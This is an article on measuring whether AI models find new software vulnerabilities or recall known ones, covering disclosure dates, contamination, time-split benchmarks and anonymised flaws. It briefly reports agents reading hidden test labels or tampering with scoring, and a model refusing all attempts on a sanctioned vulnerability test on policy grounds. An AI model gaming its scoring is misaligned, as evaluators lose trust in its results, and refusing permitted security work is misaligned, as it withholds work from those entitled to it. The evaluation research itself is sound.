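# Measuring whether AI models find new software vulnerabilities or repeat known ones

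## How a known flaw can pass for a discovery

A software vulnerability is a defect that lets someone break a security rule the software should enforce, for instance by reading another user's files or taking over a computer from across a network. Other defects are ordinary bugs. Security researchers have looked for vulnerabilities by hand and with automatic tools for decades. AI language models now also search for them and report flaws in large numbers, and people who build, maintain or depend on software want to know how good the models are at finding them.

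The usual test is to give a model a program with a flaw the tester already knows about and see whether the model reports it. Testers take most of these flaws from public records, where known flaws are documented. But developers train models on enormous amounts of public text, which may include the same records. A model that repeats what it has read gets the same score as one that found the flaw by working through the code, though only the second would be much use on a program whose flaws nobody has reported.

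### From a code change to a CVE number

Most vulnerabilities begin as an unnoticed mistake in an ordinary change to a program's code. The change ships in a release, and the flaw may then sit in public source code for years. By convention, whoever finds it tells the maintainers privately first, so that a fix is ready before attackers learn about it. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from an American centre that handles such reports, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. When the process goes as intended, outsiders learn of the flaw only in the public awareness phase, when the fix already exists.

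The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for moving data over networks, keep only reports of high or critical severity private. They ask reporters to post less severe flaws on the project's open issue tracker, where anyone can read the discussion and follow work on the fix. They fix serious flaws in a private branch, a copy of the code closed to outsiders, and merge it into the public code no more than 48 hours before the release. They also publish every report once they have dealt with it, including those that turned out to be wrong.

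A fix usually comes with a public advisory, which describes the vulnerability and the remedy, and a record in the CVE catalogue, which gives each disclosed vulnerability a number so that everyone can be sure they mean the same flaw. Authorised organisations, often the software's own makers, assign the numbers under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025). They can reserve a number while the flaw is still secret, but they must publish the record within 72 hours of disclosing the flaw, and should do so within 24. The record must name an affected product and the type of vulnerability, describe the flaw in prose, and link to at least one public reference.

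A disclosed vulnerability leaves a lot of text behind, and the CVE record is often not the earliest. An issue-tracker thread can precede it by weeks. The patch is a kind of answer key, since it marks the lines that needed changing. The year in a CVE number doesn't reliably date the disclosure, because the rules allow it to be the year someone reserved the number, and publication may follow in the next calendar year. A tester who sorts flaws by CVE number alone can therefore put some of them on the wrong side of a cutoff date.

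### The dates of CVE-2026-4747

A flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system common on servers, shows the sequence with unusually exact times. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude, and FreeBSD (2026) credited both in its advisory. Anthropic's published file on the finding, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, gives the private steps. The code change by the FreeBSD developer markj (2026), in *rpcsec_gss*, documents the history of the fix, and the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) gives the times for the CVE number.

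| Date (times in UTC) | Event | New public text |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2008 | A developer adds the flawed code | The code itself |
| 19 March 2026 | Carlini reports the flaw; maintainers acknowledge it | None |
| 24 March, 02:12 | A developer writes the fix | None |
| 24 March, 03:57 | FreeBSD reserves the CVE number | None |
| 26 March, 01:11 to 01:34 | The fix enters FreeBSD's public code | Patch and commit message |
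| 26 March, 04:28 | FreeBSD sends out the advisory | Advisory |
| 26 March, 06:21 | FreeBSD publishes the CVE record | CVE record |
| 2 June | Anthropic publishes the original report | Full technical account |

Anthropic dates the patch to 25 March, which is consistent with 01:11 UTC on the 26th because it was still early evening on the 25th in California.

When Carlini found the flaw, it was a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the maintainers and the public. On 26 March it became an N-day, a vulnerability that somebody has already disclosed, though the code had not changed. Any later test that uses the flaw is an N-day test, including trials in which other people have asked models to find it again. Success in such a test is a different kind of evidence from the original find, even if the model and the code are the same.

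Whether a model could have been trained on the answer depends on its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data is said to contain little or nothing. A model with a January 2026 cutoff cannot have learned of this flaw in training, but the training data for one with an August 2026 cutoff may include the patch, the advisory and Anthropic's long account. Contamination is the presence of a test's answers, or close hints to them, in a model's training data or in material it can look up. An early cutoff does not prevent contamination if the tester lets the model search the web or leaves the later history of the code on the test machine.

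Reworded text can also cause contamination. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes test data that entered training verbatim from test data that entered reworded, whether because a publisher wanted to hide it, people discussed the questions online, or another model had generated similar text. Both kinds of text are public for the FreeBSD flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4747* (2026), an entry in the Spanish national database, reproduces the advisory's description word for word. The commit message gives the same facts in different words, along with the CVE number, the finder and the 2008 change that caused the flaw. A developer who filtered every copy of the advisory out of the training data would still have left the commit message in.

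It is less clear how much of this exposure turns into usable memory. Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, argue that public test suites and widely reproduced CVE examples are probably in the training data of current models. They cite an analysis of software-engineering tests that found pass rates up to 4.9 times higher on leaked items. They also point out that the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of more than 80,000 artificial test cases, includes the type of flaw in its file names, so a model can get the category right without looking at the code.

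Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, found nearly the opposite. They tested models on 834 code samples from 417 Linux kernel CVEs and found no measurable advantage from contamination. When they traced the supposedly contaminated samples back to the vulnerability datasets that contained the same CVEs, 84% carried no usable memory signal, because the vulnerable function was missing or matched to something else. A shared CVE number therefore doesn't always mean that the answer leaked. The study is weaker evidence that memory is harmless, because those datasets are a small part of a large model's training data and the best detection score was 52.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Models that can barely do the task may be unable to use a hint that a stronger model would use.

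### Real, new and important

A headline count of "vulnerabilities found" combines three separate questions: whether each reported flaw is real (the software misbehaves as described), whether it is new, and whether it matters enough for anyone to act on.

The first question is whether a reported flaw is real. Carlini wrote to FreeBSD that a language model had found a flaw and that Carlini had personally checked it on a fresh machine. Carlini was "like 99%" confident, but somewhat uneasy that so serious a mistake had gone unnoticed for 17 years. FreeBSD then confirmed the flaw. Most totals include findings that were not checked this carefully, and even a checked total may show only that the flaws are real. Anthropic (2026) reported on 2 November that outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines that share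 to include duplicates and flaws the maintainers have decided not to fix.

Maintainers care whether a flaw is new to them, while evaluators care whether it was new to the model. Suppose a second researcher had used a model to find the FreeBSD flaw on 22 March 2026. For FreeBSD, the report would have been a duplicate, meaning a valid report of a flaw it already knew about. But it would have been as good evidence of the model's ability as Carlini's, because no public description existed yet for the model to remember. Conversely, a model might recall a published advisory and spot the same mistake in a different project that borrowed the code. The maintainers there would learn something they needed to know, but a tester would learn rather little about the model's ability to discover flaws.

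Even counting vulnerabilities takes judgement. The CVE Program tells its numbering organisations to ask whether two problems can be fixed independently, and to assign a single number if they are unsure. Under that rule, a model that reports five symptoms of one mistake has found one vulnerability. The organisations can also withdraw a published record if it turns out to be a duplicate or not a vulnerability.

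Whether a defect is important enough to count as a vulnerability depends on who is judging. The CVE program includes loss of availability among the security impacts that can make a defect a vulnerability. The curl maintainers, however, will probably treat a crash as an ordinary bug if a malicious server can cause nothing worse, because such a server can already do comparable harm by stalling. They also exclude small memory leaks and flaws in the project's test code. A model could therefore find many real, previously unreported crashes in curl but few or no vulnerabilities by the maintainers' standard. The FreeBSD flaw was an easy case because FreeBSD's maintainers rated its severity high, as Claude had.

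### Memory, familiarity and analysis

If a model correctly reports a flaw that was public before its training cutoff, it may have reached that answer in several ways. The simplest is that it remembers the advisory, the patch, or a blog post about the flaw. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe something similar. They asked an Anthropic model to exploit known flaws in the Linux kernel, and in a few cases it referred to walkthroughs that others had already published.

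A model may find a flaw without recalling it, by using what it learned about the product in training. It may have learned from the documentation how the program is laid out, and perhaps also that its permission checks have failed before, so it looks in the right place. It may also use more general knowledge of a type of flaw, such as the errors that can occur when programs copy data without checking its length. Finally, it can work the flaw out from the code by tracing how the program handles input until an assumption fails.

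An evaluator who wants to measure discovery has to exclude remembered advisories, because an advisory contains the answer to one flaw and may not help with the next. General security knowledge, by contrast, carries over to programs nobody has examined, and human experts rely on it too. Carlini and colleagues observe that most people who find and exploit vulnerabilities reuse known classes of flaw, and they count "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs" among the reasons models succeed. A test that removed this knowledge would measure a skill that no working researcher uses on its own.

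Whether a test should count a model's familiarity with the product depends on what the test is meant to predict. A model auditing real software would know the program's name, and a human auditor would read up on its past failures before starting. The test should therefore include familiarity if it is meant to predict how a model will do on famous open-source projects. But familiarity inflates the score if the aim is to predict how the model will do on a company's private code, so the tester should remove it.

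In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often models show prior knowledge of an application, such as its usual interfaces, or of its vulnerabilities, such as old advisories or ideas about where that product tends to fail. They built a test from 132 recent flaws in real applications and hid the applications' identities. For 20 of the flaws, they also ran a version with product names and version numbers restored, then read the records of the runs for signs of prior knowledge. With names visible, 31.3% of runs showed prior knowledge of some kind, and 24.2% showed knowledge of vulnerabilities. These figures count only what the models wrote down, so they miss any silent use of memory and may include mentions of old advisories that didn't help the model.

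### What a correct answer leaves open

Suppose a model reports 60 out of 100 publicly known flaws. You can't tell from that score how many it would find among 100 equally hard flaws that nobody has written about. If it remembered all 60 and can't work out any, it would find none. If it worked out all 60, it would find about 60. If it remembered 20 and worked out half of the other 80, it would find about 50.

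A model's explanation holds more information than what *Beyond True or False* (2026) calls the "single bit" of a right or wrong verdict, but it is unreliable evidence of how the model reached that verdict. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) had two security experts check the explanations that four models gave for 64 pairs of functions, each made up of a vulnerable function and its patched version. About 60% of the correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. One model, Sonnet-5, appealed to outside knowledge such as a CVE or a known fix in 44% of its responses, and the experts judged 61% of those claims wrong. The other three models almost never appealed to outside knowledge. The sample covers one type of memory flaw, and the models saw short extracts instead of whole programs, so the percentages may not apply to a model that can run the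 software. Still, a model that cites a CVE may be remembering it wrongly, and a model that cites none may still be relying on memory.

Given the vulnerable and patched versions of a Linux kernel function, Sonnet-5 called both vulnerable and cited a CVE in support. If only the vulnerable version were scored, its answer would count as correct. But since it gave the same verdict after the patch, it is very unlikely to have based that verdict on the lines the patch changed. The model may have been reciting something it associated with the function, or it may call most code vulnerable.

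*Sifting the Noise* (2026) tested for memory more directly. It gave three models only the file names of cases in the OWASP Benchmark, a public security test suite, and asked which cases were vulnerable. The models were right between 49.8% and 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. A search of 15,636 records of runs for phrases such as "I've seen this before" also found no claim of earlier exposure. The file-name test rules out a memorised list of answers by case number, but the models might still remember a case when shown its code. The search of the records would miss any memory that a model didn't mention.

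A transcript can mention known vulnerabilities without making clear whether the model relied on memory to find a flaw. In one run described by Yang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found an authorisation flaw in Graylog, a program for managing system logs. During the run, it wrote that it was looking at known Graylog vulnerabilities and gave a CVE number with placeholder letters instead of digits. It may have partly remembered something useful, but the placeholder suggests that it was not recalling a particular advisory and found the flaw by testing the application. Three other models also tried to recall Graylog flaws and failed to find this one. Carlini and colleagues avoid this problem by using zero-days, which no training text can describe. With flaws that are already public, the tester has to control what the model could have known before the run starts, because the transcript will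 not settle the question afterwards.

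## Testing on flaws disclosed after the model was trained

A model can't have memorized a flaw description published after its developer collected the training data. Many evaluators therefore use a time split, which sorts flaws by whether they became public before or after the model's knowledge cutoff. Some score the model only on the newer flaws. Others test it on both groups and compare the scores, because they expect a model that relies on memory to do worse on the newer flaws.

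If the dates are right, the score on newer flaws measures what the model can do without remembering the answers. Comparing it with the score on older flaws is meant to show how much memory adds to the latter, but that works only if the two groups are also equally hard.

Neither version removes everything the model may have read about the program. The flawed lines in FreeBSD had been public for 17 years before anyone reported them, so a model may well have seen them in training, along with the documentation and older advisories. An older advisory can even hint at the answer, if its patch fixed only part of a mistake and a later CVE covers the rest. To remove this familiarity as well, testers have to hide the program's identity, as Yang, Xu and colleagues did with their 132 recent flaws.

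### Tests made only of newer flaws

Winfunc Research runs N-Day-Bench, which takes new test cases every month from GitHub's security advisory database. According to AI Beat (2026), each run screens 1,000 advisories and keeps those that meet its quality criteria and appeared after the models' cutoffs. Every model gets the same harness and context. In April 2026, 47 advisories qualified. GPT-5.4 scored 83.93, followed by GLM-5.1 at 80.13, Claude Opus 4.6 at 79.95, Kimi K2.5 at 77.18 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 68.50.

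If the dates are right, the models can't have scored this high just by remembering advisories. But the scores don't measure false alarms, because all the code in the April run contained a flaw. The test's creator has acknowledged this gap and promised to fill it. The ranking near the top is also uncertain, because GPT-5.4 led by less than 4 points, and a score near 80% on 47 cases would have a standard error of about 6 points if each case were simply marked right or wrong. AI Beat also questions how rejecting 95% of advisories affects the sample, since those that remain may lean towards particular types of flaw or particular projects.

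The monthly refresh is necessary because newer models may have seen the older flaws in training. A model with an August 2026 cutoff, for example, could have read every advisory in the April run. But because the flaws change each month, a higher score in May than in April may only mean that May's flaws were easier, unless someone also runs the older models on May's flaws.

*CVE-Factory* (2026) introduces LiveCVEBench, a benchmark of 190 tasks in 14 programming languages that grows as new CVEs appear. The additions are meant partly to avoid contamination and partly to keep the test representative. *CVE-Factory* finds that the mix of disclosed vulnerabilities shifts over time, so a fixed test gradually stops resembling the flaws that models meet in practice.

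*Sifting the Noise* used newer code as a third check for contamination, after a file-name probe and a search of the run records found no sign of memorised answers. In the study, a scanning tool flags suspicious lines of code and a model decides which warnings are false alarms. The researchers chose five C and C++ projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously tests open-source software. Developers had fixed a flaw in each project between January and March 2026, 10 to 12 months after the cutoff of Claude Sonnet 4, the model under test. The researchers rebuilt each project as it stood just before its fix, ran the scanner CodeQL on it, and drew 50 of the 804 eligible warnings at random. Two people labelled the sample independently, agreed on 43 warnings and settled the other seven by discussion. They judged 22 of the 50 to be false alarms.

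Working as an agent that could open files and run commands, Sonnet 4 correctly dismissed 21 of the 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed one real problem. Given a single prompt and no tools, the same model identified only 8 of the 22. The dates here are unusually safe, but they probably matter less than the labels. The scanner raised warnings throughout the projects, including in code that may have been public for years, but the model could not have read the raters' verdicts on those warnings because the raters produced them for the study.

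The same model and agent had removed about 94% of the false alarms in the Java code of the OWASP Benchmark, but only 64% of those in a sample from older real-world Java projects. They therefore did better on the post-cutoff code than on either older set. But the sets differ in programming language and kinds of warning, which can easily affect the results more than memory does, so there is little reason to think that training on the older projects hurt performance.

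### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEC-bench*, directly compared how models perform on flaws from before and after their training cutoffs. The full test consists of 200 known flaws in C and C++ projects. The models receive a description of each flaw, so they don't have to discover it. They must either write a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the flaw, or patch the code. For the before-and-after comparison, Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku because their early cutoffs, in September and August 2023, left more later flaws to test. They drew 15 flaws at random from before the cutoff and 15 from after it.

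| Task | Model | Solved, before cutoff | Solved, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept | GPT-4o | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Proof of concept | Claude 3 Haiku | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Patching | GPT-4o | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Patching | Claude 3 Haiku | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

One flaw in 15 is 6.7 percentage points, so every difference in the table amounts to a single flaw. GPT-4o scored 6.7 points higher at patching flaws disclosed after its cutoff than at patching earlier ones, while Haiku scored 6.7 points lower. Lee and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.27).

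That is true, but a sample this small could reveal only a very large effect. If GPT-4o had patched 5 of the 15 newer flaws, it would have had to patch at least 12 of the 15 older ones for Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, to give a p-value below 0.05. Chance variation between runs is also large. When Lee and colleagues ran another model, o3-mini, five times on a set of 80 flaws, its success rate had a standard deviation of 7.9 points, which is larger than any gap in the table.

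The proof-of-concept rows are even weaker evidence about memory, because GPT-4o solved only one of its 30 tasks and Haiku solved none. The models also received a description of every flaw, old or new, so remembering an advisory would have helped them less than in a test of discovery.

A larger sample would reduce the noise but would not make the two groups equally hard. Suppose a model can work out a share *a* of the older flaws and a share *b* of the newer ones, and that it remembers a share *r* of the older flaws it could not work out. The difference between its older and newer scores is then:

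gap = (*a* − *b*) + *r*(1 − *a*)

Here *a* − *b* is the difference in difficulty and *r*(1 − *a*) is what memory adds. If *a* is 40%, *b* is 52% and *r* is 20%, the model scores 52% on both groups, so the gap is zero even though memory added 12 points to its score on the older flaws. A model that remembers nothing will still show a 12-point gap if it can work out 52% of the older flaws and 40% of the newer ones.

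*A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) used far more flaws, 192 from before the cutoffs and 192 from after. Three small models judged how urgent each flaw was, for example whether attackers were already using it. The models tended to do better on the newer flaws, with an average F1 score of 0.44 after the cutoffs and 0.39 before them (p = 0.075). F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms.

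Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that the training data contained outdated and conflicting reports about the older flaws, which lowered the models' scores on them. If so, exposure to public records can lower a score as well as raise it. But the newer flaws may just have been easier to classify. The p-value doesn't rule this out, because all 144 combinations of model, prompt and question behind it used the same two sets of flaws. An easier set of newer flaws would have raised the scores for many of those combinations at once.

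*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well nine models could attack websites built to be vulnerable. The sites contained 208 public CVEs and 83 weaknesses that were undisclosed or had no CVE number, such as weak passwords and misconfigurations. The study put CVEs from before a model's cutoff in one group and everything else in another, so the groups differ in more than their dates. For GPT-4o, only 53 of the 136 entries in the "post-cutoff or undisclosed" group were CVEs from after the cutoff. For Qwen-Plus, which had a later cutoff, it was 11 of 94.

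All nine models did better on the pre-cutoff group at listing a site's possible weaknesses. Their lists overlapped more with the experts' lists, by 0.10 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. But all nine did worse on that group at writing a working exploit, by 0.29 to 0.75. Yang, Cheng and colleagues found no consistent advantage across the stages of an attack and concluded that exposure to public CVE information had a limited effect.

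That conclusion is premature, because models can have a disadvantage in writing exploits and still have an advantage in listing weaknesses. The pattern was perfectly consistent in listing, where memory should help most. But memory may not be the cause. The models planned web searches that a program then ran, so they could also find CVEs from after their cutoffs. Weaknesses without a CVE number were harder to look up because people describe them in scattered blog posts and forum threads, and the models found only 17% of them on average. One scenario depended on a zero-day with no public documentation, and every model missed it. Models that relied on published descriptions would probably miss it, but one flaw is weak evidence.

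The most consistent drop comes from LiveCVEBench. *CVE-Factory* reports results for ten models in four agent frameworks and divides the CVEs at each model's release date. Every model did worse on CVEs from after its release, except Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the Terminus-2 framework. The paper's two explanations are that the models may have seen the older flaws in training and that the flaws themselves may have changed.

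Using a different date for each model does not separate these explanations. If newly disclosed flaws are getting steadily harder, every model will do worse on the later ones, whichever date is used. The evidence for memory would be stronger if models released before a batch of flaws was disclosed did badly on it, while equally capable models trained after the disclosure did not.

### When the dates are wrong

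Developers often give a training cutoff as a month, which testers must interpret. Al Haddad and colleagues put Claude 3 Haiku's cutoff at 1 August 2023, while Lee and colleagues say only August 2023, so an advisory from 20 August could fall on either side. Al Haddad and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out flaws disclosed in the three months between their models' earliest and latest cutoffs. Such a buffer leaves fewer flaws to test, but it removes those that may have been disclosed before a model's cutoff.

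A developer may also train a model further on material newer than its stated cutoff. If scores plotted by month of disclosure stay high for some time past the cutoff and then fall, that is one sign of such training.

A model's release date is a safer dividing line than its training cutoff, because a version whose weights no longer change cannot contain text written after its release. In a before-and-after comparison, however, flaws disclosed between the cutoff and the release then count as "before" even if the model never saw them, which dilutes any effect of memory. The version also has to stay fixed, since a developer can put an updated model behind the same product name. *Sifting the Noise* records exact versions. Its version of Claude Sonnet 4 is dated 14 May 2025, more than eight months before the earliest of the five projects' fixes, so even unannounced training after the cutoff could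 not have included them.

The disclosure date is just as easy to get wrong. Lee and colleagues sorted flaws by the date their CVE numbers were reserved, but the public bug reports their system collects can be older. A flaw can therefore end up in the "after" group even though its description was available before the cutoff.

GitHub's advisory database, the source for N-Day-Bench, also has delays. Help Net Security's *In GitHub’s advisory pipeline, some advisories move faster than others* describes two routes into it. Maintainers write some advisories in their own repositories, often while still preparing a fix, and since June 2022 GitHub has reviewed 95% of these within five days of publication. The others come mainly from the NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. GitHub has reviewed 78% of those within five days, but reviews often take weeks. A tester who dates flaws by GitHub's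 review will therefore count some weeks-old disclosures as new.

A fix is often public before any advisory. The curl maintainers' 48-hour limit applies only to serious flaws, so fixes for less severe ones can be public for much longer before a release. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch as a roadmap to the bug. For the Firefox patches that Anthropic studied, the median wait until release was 19 days, which is fast for the industry. A test that used the release or advisory date as its cutoff could treat a flaw as unseen when its patch had been public for nearly three weeks. The date of the code change is a safer cutoff, though the flaw may have been discussed publicly before it was fixed.

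These dating mistakes are hard to spot in the results. They put exposed flaws among the supposedly clean ones, which shrinks the gap in scores between the two groups and makes the test look less contaminated than it is.

### Answers within reach during the test

Correct dates don't help if the model can look up the answer while it works. Most projects keep their code in Git, a system that stores every past change. If a tester copies a project and sets the code back to its vulnerable version, the later fix may still be in the copy.

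*VEX-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can judge if a flaw in a third-party component puts a program at risk. It gives them a snapshot of the code without its Git history. Each agent works in an isolated container that holds neither the correct labels nor the scoring files. The paper cites recent work showing that agents can access hidden labels or tamper with the scoring to raise their results.

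The material a tester gives the model can also contain the answer. Developers sometimes post a candidate patch in the discussion of a bug report, and a model could copy it, so Lee and colleagues inspected the reports in their test by hand. They removed the patches and kept the rest of the conversation, which an engineer fixing the flaw would normally have. A test of discovery would have to leave out the whole report, since it identifies the flaw.

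Whether to allow web access is a harder question, because it depends on whether the answers are online. *VEX-Bench* considers it acceptable because security experts wrote the labels for the test, so the correct answers are not online. An agent can read about the vulnerability, but it still has to work out whether the particular program is at risk. In a test of discovery that uses public flaws, an agent with web access could find the answer in the advisory.

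*Sifting the Noise* switched off browsing where it could, then checked whether this made a difference. On 50 false alarms from the OWASP Benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly dismissed 43 without a browser and 41 with one, so it evidently gained little from the web. But the check covers one model on one test, and a stronger model might search more effectively or look up the benchmark's published results.

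Leaks of this kind are easier to detect than memory, which may leave no trace in a transcript. A model normally has to issue a search or a command to read a page or an old code change, and a complete record of the run will include that search or command.

Material stored in the system around the model is less visible. A security company may combine a model with conventional testing tools, notes from earlier runs and collections of past flaws, and the model's cutoff doesn't apply to any of these. TrendAI (2026), a security company, reported a score of about 97% on CyberGym, a test from the University of California, Berkeley, in which systems have to reproduce known flaws. CyberGym contains 1,507 confirmed vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. TrendAI's system scored about 12 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and 13 points higher than Claude Mythos 5. The company attributes its result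 to the system rather than to a better model, and about 30% of the system's proofs of concept involved no call to a language model.

A split at the model's cutoff would be irrelevant for that 30%, because no model took part in producing those proofs. The system may have had stored answers to the test, or it may have used conventional tools, which can also produce proofs of concept. If it used conventional tools, the result is a real achievement of the system but little evidence about the model. Swapping in a weaker model would not show which explanation is right, because the score would stay high either way. To tell them apart, a tester would have to know what the system held before the run began and when each item was written.

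## Hiding, altering or planting the flaw

A time split works only for flaws disclosed after a model's cutoff, and fewer flaws qualify with each newer model. It also lets the model use anything it learned about the product in training. A tester can avoid both problems with a held-out target, which is software or a flaw that the tester has kept from the public, or altered so that the answer can't be in a model's training data.

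To make such a target, a tester can take a real, published flaw and remove whatever identifies the software around it. The tester can also move a known kind of flaw into a different program, where the old advisory doesn't identify the faulty lines, or plant a new flaw in real software or in a program written for the test. These methods make remembered answers less useful, but they also change the task, sometimes making it easier or harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

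### Removing the software's identity

AnonVul, Yang and colleagues' test of 132 recent flaws, hides the software's identity. They started from flaws disclosed between 1 January 2025 and 1 March 2026 and kept those in business logic, where an application fails to enforce its own rules about who may do what. For example, one customer might be able to read another's order. Nothing crashes and the response looks normal, so a model has to work out the rules before it can recognise a violation. They excluded 22 of the 154 candidates because the flaws needed licensed software or the public record held too little evidence to rebuild them. The remaining flaws cover nine programming languages and 36 types of weakness.

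For each flaw, the researchers removed or changed product names, version numbers, advisory numbers, and combinations of web addresses, headers and ports that would identify the product. They kept the roles, permissions, workflows and relations between objects, because a model needs those to find the flaw. Graylog, for example, became "operations-console", with a new address for the vulnerable function and 13 other changes. The researchers then searched the source code for leftover clues, used the application as an ordinary user would, and searched its pages and responses. They repeated both searches until no known clue remained.

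Renaming can break a program or accidentally remove the flaw. Each task therefore has a reference proof of concept, which human reviewers checked against the advisory and the patch. After the renaming, the researchers ran it on a vulnerable build and a patched build of the application. It had to produce the violation on the vulnerable build and fail on the patched one. The same two runs tested the oracle, an automatic check for whether a model has shown the flaw. The oracle had to detect the violation in the first run and report nothing in the second.

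Six models, each in an agent harness, made one attempt at every flaw with only the running application and another with the source code as well. Each attempt had a limit of 20 minutes and $5. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, succeeding in 61 of 264 attempts (23.11%). Its success rate was 19.70% without the source code and 26.52% with it. Together, the six models solved 63 of the 132 flaws at least once. These scores are weak evidence of what the strongest current models can do. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra ten of the unsolved flaws, but it refused all 20 attempts on policy grounds, so it has no score.

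### Putting the names back

When Yang and colleagues restored the names for 20 of the flaws, they still kept the advisory and the exploit from the models. Six models at two levels of access make 12 attempts per flaw, or 240 in all. With the identity hidden, 51 succeeded (21.25%). With it visible, 98 did (40.83%). The paper also reports that 64 attempts went from failure to success and 17 went the other way, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

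| | Solved, identity visible | Not solved, identity visible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, identity hidden | 34 | 17 | 51 |
| Not solved, identity hidden | 64 | 125 | 189 |
| Total | 98 | 142 | 240 |

The gap is 64 − 17 = 47 attempts, or 19.58 percentage points. Those 47 need not all involve flaws the models remembered, because a product's name can help in other ways. Written signs of prior knowledge appeared in 31.3% of visible attempts, or about 75 of the 240, and signs of knowledge of vulnerabilities appeared in 24.2%, or about 58. Even if all 75 had succeeded, at least 23 of the 98 successes would have come from attempts with no written sign of prior knowledge, though the models may have remembered some of those flaws without writing that they did.

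Copyparty, a file-sharing program, had the largest reported jump. Only 2 of 12 attempts succeeded with its name hidden, but all 12 succeeded with the name visible. In one of the visible runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned Copyparty's search interface before it found the flaw. It could have learned about that interface from ordinary documentation, without reading the advisory. Copyparty's flaw is only one of the 20 in the comparison, but it accounts for 10 of the 47 extra successes. Without it, the gap falls to about 16 points.

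Knowing the program's name sometimes hurt a model's performance. When told the name of Gitea, a program for hosting code, Kimi K2.6 recalled several old Gitea CVEs and spent the run pursuing similar ideas. It never found the flaw under test, which was in a different part of the permission rules. But chance must account for some of the 17 losses, and for some of the 64 gains, because each model had only one attempt under each condition. The researchers know of five successful attempts elsewhere in the study that failed when they ran them again.

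The researchers picked the 20 flaws to balance successes and failures in the main test, and the models solved more of them with names hidden (21.25%) than they did across all 132 (14.58%). The gap on the full set could therefore be larger or smaller. Still, the comparison is fairly good evidence that knowing a product's name helps these models a lot.

### When new names make code harder to read

Renaming can lower a model's score even if the model had memorised nothing, because names can give useful hints. A variable called "unchecked_length" would help a human reader too. In *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025), most models did worse on the OWASP Benchmark after the researchers renamed things in the code, although the flaws were unchanged.

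*When Names Disappear* (2025) gives some evidence that memory is part of the reason. In its tests, models predicted programs' outputs, and hiding the names consistently lowered their accuracy. When the researchers changed the programs' inputs so that the original answers were wrong, the models sometimes gave those answers anyway. They did so much less often, and in many cases never, when the names were hidden. Familiar names apparently helped the models recall memorized answers. The task was not to find vulnerabilities, though, so it is hard to say how much of the drop on a security test has the same cause.

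A control experiment in *RustMizan* (2026) shows what heavy memorisation would look like. The test contains 42 real memory flaws in programs written in Rust. Its tools can change the code's layout, loops and names without changing its behaviour, and they track the flawed lines so that the answer key stays correct. When the researchers deliberately trained three open models on the original test, the models' scores for pointing to the right lines rose by 47 to 72 points out of 100. Altering the code then cut the scores by 44 to 77 points.

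Four commercial models showed nothing like this. Their average score fell by only 0.5 points after the rewrite, and the researchers found no overall sign of contamination. The average is a bit misleading, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each lost between 1.1 and 3.5 points, while Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 5. The models also scored only about 20 before the rewrite, so they can't have remembered many of the answers. In one run, however, Gemini recalled a CVE number and line numbers that nobody had given it. The models are therefore very unlikely to have memorised the flaws wholesale, but they may have remembered a few.

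Misleading comments and names lowered the average by 5.6 points, more than neutral rewriting did. Someone who anonymises software has to choose replacement names carefully, because a name that makes dangerous code sound safe would lower the score of even a model that remembered nothing.

### Moving a known flaw into another program

Renaming leaves the flawed code in the same place. If a tester instead recreates the mistake in a different program, a model that has memorized the original advisory can use it to identify the kind of error to look for, but not its location. The model can also still use its general knowledge of flaw types.

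*CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) plants flaws in C and C++ projects. One of its procedures looks for functions that resemble those with past CVEs. A model then introduces a similar mistake, using the vulnerable and fixed versions of the old function as an example. The altered project must still pass all its own tests, since real vulnerabilities survive such tests too. A proof of concept must also trigger the flaw in the altered version but not in the clean one. The final set contains 1,034 flaws in 80 projects, including some that weren't based on particular CVEs.

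To check realism, the researchers measured how close together the changed lines were and compared this with real patches. The difference was no larger than the one between two collections of real patches. This is reassuring but covers only one property of a flaw. The collection was made for training models rather than testing them, and the training results are better evidence. Training on it raised models' scores at patching the real flaws in SEC-bench by 3.3 to 14.7 points, which would be unlikely if the artificial flaws had nothing in common with real ones. However, some of the improvement may just reflect practice, because the training tasks had the same format as the test. Patching a flaw is also a different skill from finding one.

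A tester also has to decide how much to tell the model. ZeroDayBench has 22 tasks and five levels of information, and varying the level helps show where a model fails. A model that succeeds only when given more detail probably had trouble finding the flaw, while one that fails even with full detail has trouble with a later step. Scores at the more detailed levels are weak evidence of discovery, so an average over all five would be hard to interpret.

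### Planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge

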